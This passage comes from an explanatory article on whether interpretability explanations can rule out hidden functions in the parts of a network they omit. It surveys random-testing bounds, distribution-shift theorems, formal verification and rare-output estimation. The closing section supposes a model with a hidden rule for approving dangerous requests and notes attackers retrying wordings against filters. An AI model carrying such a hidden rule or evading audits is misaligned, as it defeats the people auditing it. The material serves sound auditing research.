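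Studies that predict errors in advance are less vulnerable to this problem, especially when they also count their unsuccessful predictions, as Gandelsman and colleagues did. But selection can also hide real cases. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding harmful or unexpected components in image models, including a skin cancer classifier. The tool describes each component using the images that activate it most. This kind of audit can catch a component whose dominant function is a bad rule, but it is likely to miss one that causes errors through a weaker response. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence about how common such failures are.

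## What would it take to rule out an important function in the dropped part?

Nobody can yet rule out an important function in the part of a large language model that an explanation drops. Random testing can show that such a function rarely matters on ordinary inputs, but it can't rule out rare failures or failures on inputs that an attacker chooses. Stronger methods so far give guarantees only for small networks or single layers.

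### What random testing can show

Suppose a researcher compares an explanation with the network on n independent random inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with it is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. But a rate just below that limit would mean almost 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the researcher would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

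The rule treats each test as a pass or a fail. For a measure like KL divergence, which can take any value from zero up, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a similar bound on a percentile:

1. Measure the divergence on n independent inputs and sort the results from lowest to highest.
2. Choose a percentile and add a small safety margin. For the 99th percentile with a margin of half a point, take the result 99.5 percent of the way up the list.
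3. Use the binomial distribution to calculate the probability that this result is at least as high as the true percentile.

| Percentile | Margin | Inputs needed for 95% confidence | Result to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 59 | Largest |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 1,049 | Sixth-largest |

The 95th-percentile row is another example of the rule of three. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The rule gives 3 ÷ 59, or about 0.05, which matches the 5 percent of the distribution above that percentile.

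A bound on the 99th percentile of divergence doesn't limit the divergence on the worst 1 percent of inputs. In the matched test of the indirect-object circuit, the largest divergence was about three and a half times the 99th percentile. A function that matters on one input in a thousand could have an effect of any size there without changing the bound.

The inputs also have to be independent. The million pairs in the main circuit test reused the same 1,000 prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as only 1,000 samples. That gives about 93 percent confidence for the 99th percentile with the half-point margin.

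Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of input sampled. The indirect-object prompts mention eight objects, and the researchers ask what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb. Sampling more prompts with the same eight objects would not answer that question.

### Shifting the inputs toward the errors

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a simplified model can match on average and still do much worse when the mix of inputs changes. The theorem compares a model built from an explanation with a "ground-truth model". Suppose their average losses differ by at most ε₀ on the original inputs, but on some group of inputs, A, the explanation's loss is higher by an average of at least δ. If someone replaces a fraction λ of the original inputs with inputs from A, then

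explanation's extra loss ≥ λδ − ε₀

For example, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Overall, the two error rates are within 0.1 percentage points of each other (ε₀ = 0.001), but in group A the explanation's error rate is 50 points higher (δ = 0.5). To make the explanation at least 10 points worse overall, an attacker needs

λ = (0.1 + 0.001) ÷ 0.5 = 0.202

so about a fifth of the inputs have to come from A.

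The result holds no matter how rare A was to begin with, even if A contained only one input in 100,000, too few for ordinary testing to detect.

Li calls such a shift modest, but in this example it makes inputs from A about 20,000 times as common. An accidental change in how people use a model would rarely do that, but an attacker who knew what the inputs in A had in common could do it easily. The theorem assumes that A exists and gives no way to find it. Because the proof uses only averages, it also works if a neural network replaces the ground-truth model.

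### Searching for the largest mismatch

Researchers can look for group A directly by searching for inputs on which the explanation and the network differ most. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for SAEs and transcoders. They start with a sentence, replace some of its words with synonyms or have a language model rephrase it, and record a layer's activations for each version. The lowest and highest values of each entry define a box. They then look for the point in the box with the largest reconstruction error:

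gap = largest |hᵢ − ĥᵢ| over every entry i and every h in the box

This measures the largest error caused by leaving out the dropped part, rather than the average error. A search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also used to attack image classifiers, gives a lower bound on the largest error but not an upper bound, because a better search might find a larger one.

For the upper bound, Ladner and Althoff use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network could compute from any input in a given range. For example, if x and y each lie between 0 and 1, a simple verifier can calculate limits of −1 and 1 for x − y, even if x and y are always equal and the true answer is 0. Such limits are correct but much too wide, and the excess can build up over many layers until the result is useless.

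In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the verifier's conservative estimates can't be the only reason for the larger gap there. The calculation took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. When the researchers retrained one SAE to keep the verified gap small, the upper bound fell by about 90 percent. Even so, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Part of the reason may be GPT-2's own sensitivity to small changes, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 percent of the time.

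The box has two weaknesses as a test for hidden functions. It may include combinations of activations that no sentence produces, so the largest error in it might never occur in practice. It also covers only variations on one sentence. Ladner and Althoff have verified single layers in GPT-2 and in models with roughly one to three billion parameters, but they have not yet combined these results into a proof about a whole model.

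For circuits, researchers can compare the final outputs instead. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set everything outside a circuit to zero and use a verifier to check that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every possible small change to an image. They compared circuits that they had checked only on sample images with circuits that they had verified at every step:

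| Image task | Sampled circuits that held for every small change | Average size, sampled → verified | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

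All the verified circuits matched the network on nearby images, and on average they had only about one to three more components than the sampled circuits. So in these small networks, most of what the sampled circuits left out was unnecessary for matching the network on nearby images, and adding a few components fixed the failures. Finding a sampled circuit took less than half a second, and finding a verified one took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

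### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A researcher who can't rule out a behavior might still estimate how often it occurs. Wu and Hilton tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using models with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code, they tried to estimate how often each of many chosen tokens would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these with about 4.3 billion runs per model and kind of input, but allowed each estimation method only the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

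The most accurate approach was importance sampling, which *Beyond Top Activations* used to choose images for human raters. Here it favors inputs that are likely to produce the target token. Each test runs the whole network, so the method doesn't need an explanation and doesn't leave out any part of the network, but it has to find inputs that produce the token.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find such an input. It splits the network's final internal state into the part along one chosen direction and everything else, and assumes that the two vary independently. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The two values should then coincide once in 100 million inputs, so a sample of 65,536 inputs would contain each value six or seven times but probably never both together. The method pairs every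 sampled value of one part with every sampled value of the other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

This estimate relies on an assumption of independence instead of an explanation. It would be too low if a rarely active component made the two unusual values occur together. The method did worse than importance sampling in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton give an example where searching for inputs is hopeless. If a model computed SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into an apparently random string, nobody could find an input that produced a particular output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating every output as equally likely.

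*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one internal state in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the chance of reaching the eighth level is one in 100 million. At each step, the method discards the states that fell short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly, while keeping them close to the states that the model usually produces. This method was more accurate than the independence method in the one-layer and four-layer models when the scoring penalized high and low estimates about equally. When the scoring penalized low estimates much more, the independence method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which may be the safer mistake in an audit of catastrophic failures.

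Newer methods also work on much larger models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal state to judge which partly written answers are most likely to lead to a rare failure, and devotes more samples to those. This method was more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, in both small and modern large models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe responses in ten open-weight models and in commercial models that researchers can access only through an interface. Its estimates agree closely with direct sampling where both are possible, but the study doesn't validate them for much rarer events.

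All these methods require researchers to specify the behavior and the distribution of inputs in advance, which is difficult for a function that nobody has discovered. Researchers could instead estimate how often the explanation's output differs from the network's by more than some amount, such as 5 nats. This would cover unknown functions too, but the estimate would still depend on the chosen inputs.

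### Proving a bound from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that its accuracy is at least a certain percentage. They trained 151 one-layer models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

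Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove its exact accuracy, but this is impractical for larger tasks. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. The proof assumes the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves unexplained, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". Suppose the explained part of a model puts the correct answer 3 points ahead, and each unexplained part could reduce that lead by at most 1 point. The answer is certain to be correct with two unexplained parts, but with four, the proof must count it as wrong, even if the four effects always cancel in practice.

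| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use a little of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on how the parts combine | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' actual accuracy is 99.9 percent in every row, so the lower guarantees come from assuming the worst about parts that do little harm. For example, removing the part of attention that depends on a number's position in the list left accuracy essentially unchanged. The part that depends on the numbers themselves has one main direction, about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind it separately and assumed the small errors would combine in the worst way, the guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short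 explanation for why such errors don't build up.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation, but in practice people had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one set of features to rebuild activations at many layers. For each input, the proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron, and the combined size of the others determines the error.

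In a language model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature at a typical neuron made up only 30 percent of the total feature strength. Keeping only the largest features in the middle layer preserved 10 percent of the performance that the full set of features recovered. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the weaker features, which raised the figure to 63 percent. The network hadn't changed, so some of the weaker features' apparent importance must have come from how the standard crosscoder divided up the activations. The proof gives a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of neurons, but the errors are still too large to give one for the whole model.

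Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the unexplained noise instead of assuming the worst. Assuming independence, as Wu and Hilton do, could produce much tighter bounds. However, those bounds would no longer protect against an attacker who chooses inputs on which many small errors point the same way, as in attacks that exploit superposition.

### When is an incomplete explanation enough?

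Most people who use explanations don't need a guarantee of this kind. Li asked GPT-4o to predict artificial credit scores from four facts about each borrower. Its typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation of the scoring formula, 3.36 with an explanation that contained 10 percent noise, and 0.81 with the correct one. The noisy explanation clearly improved average performance, though a noisy explanation differs from one that omits a rule for rare cases.

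An explanation can also be incomplete and still identify a real problem. Yona and colleagues found the neurons that make Llama 2 fail on repeated words, and fixed the failure, without understanding the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues use partial graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku to form hypotheses, which they then test with experiments. In both cases, researchers can test a function they have found without knowing what else the network does.

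A single omitted function can falsify a claim of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden rule for approving dangerous requests. How much this matters depends on who chooses the inputs and how much harm a failure would do. For software that sorts holiday photos, a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 is probably good enough. The same test result would be poor evidence that a filter on dangerous requests is reliable, because attackers can try many wordings and reuse any that work.
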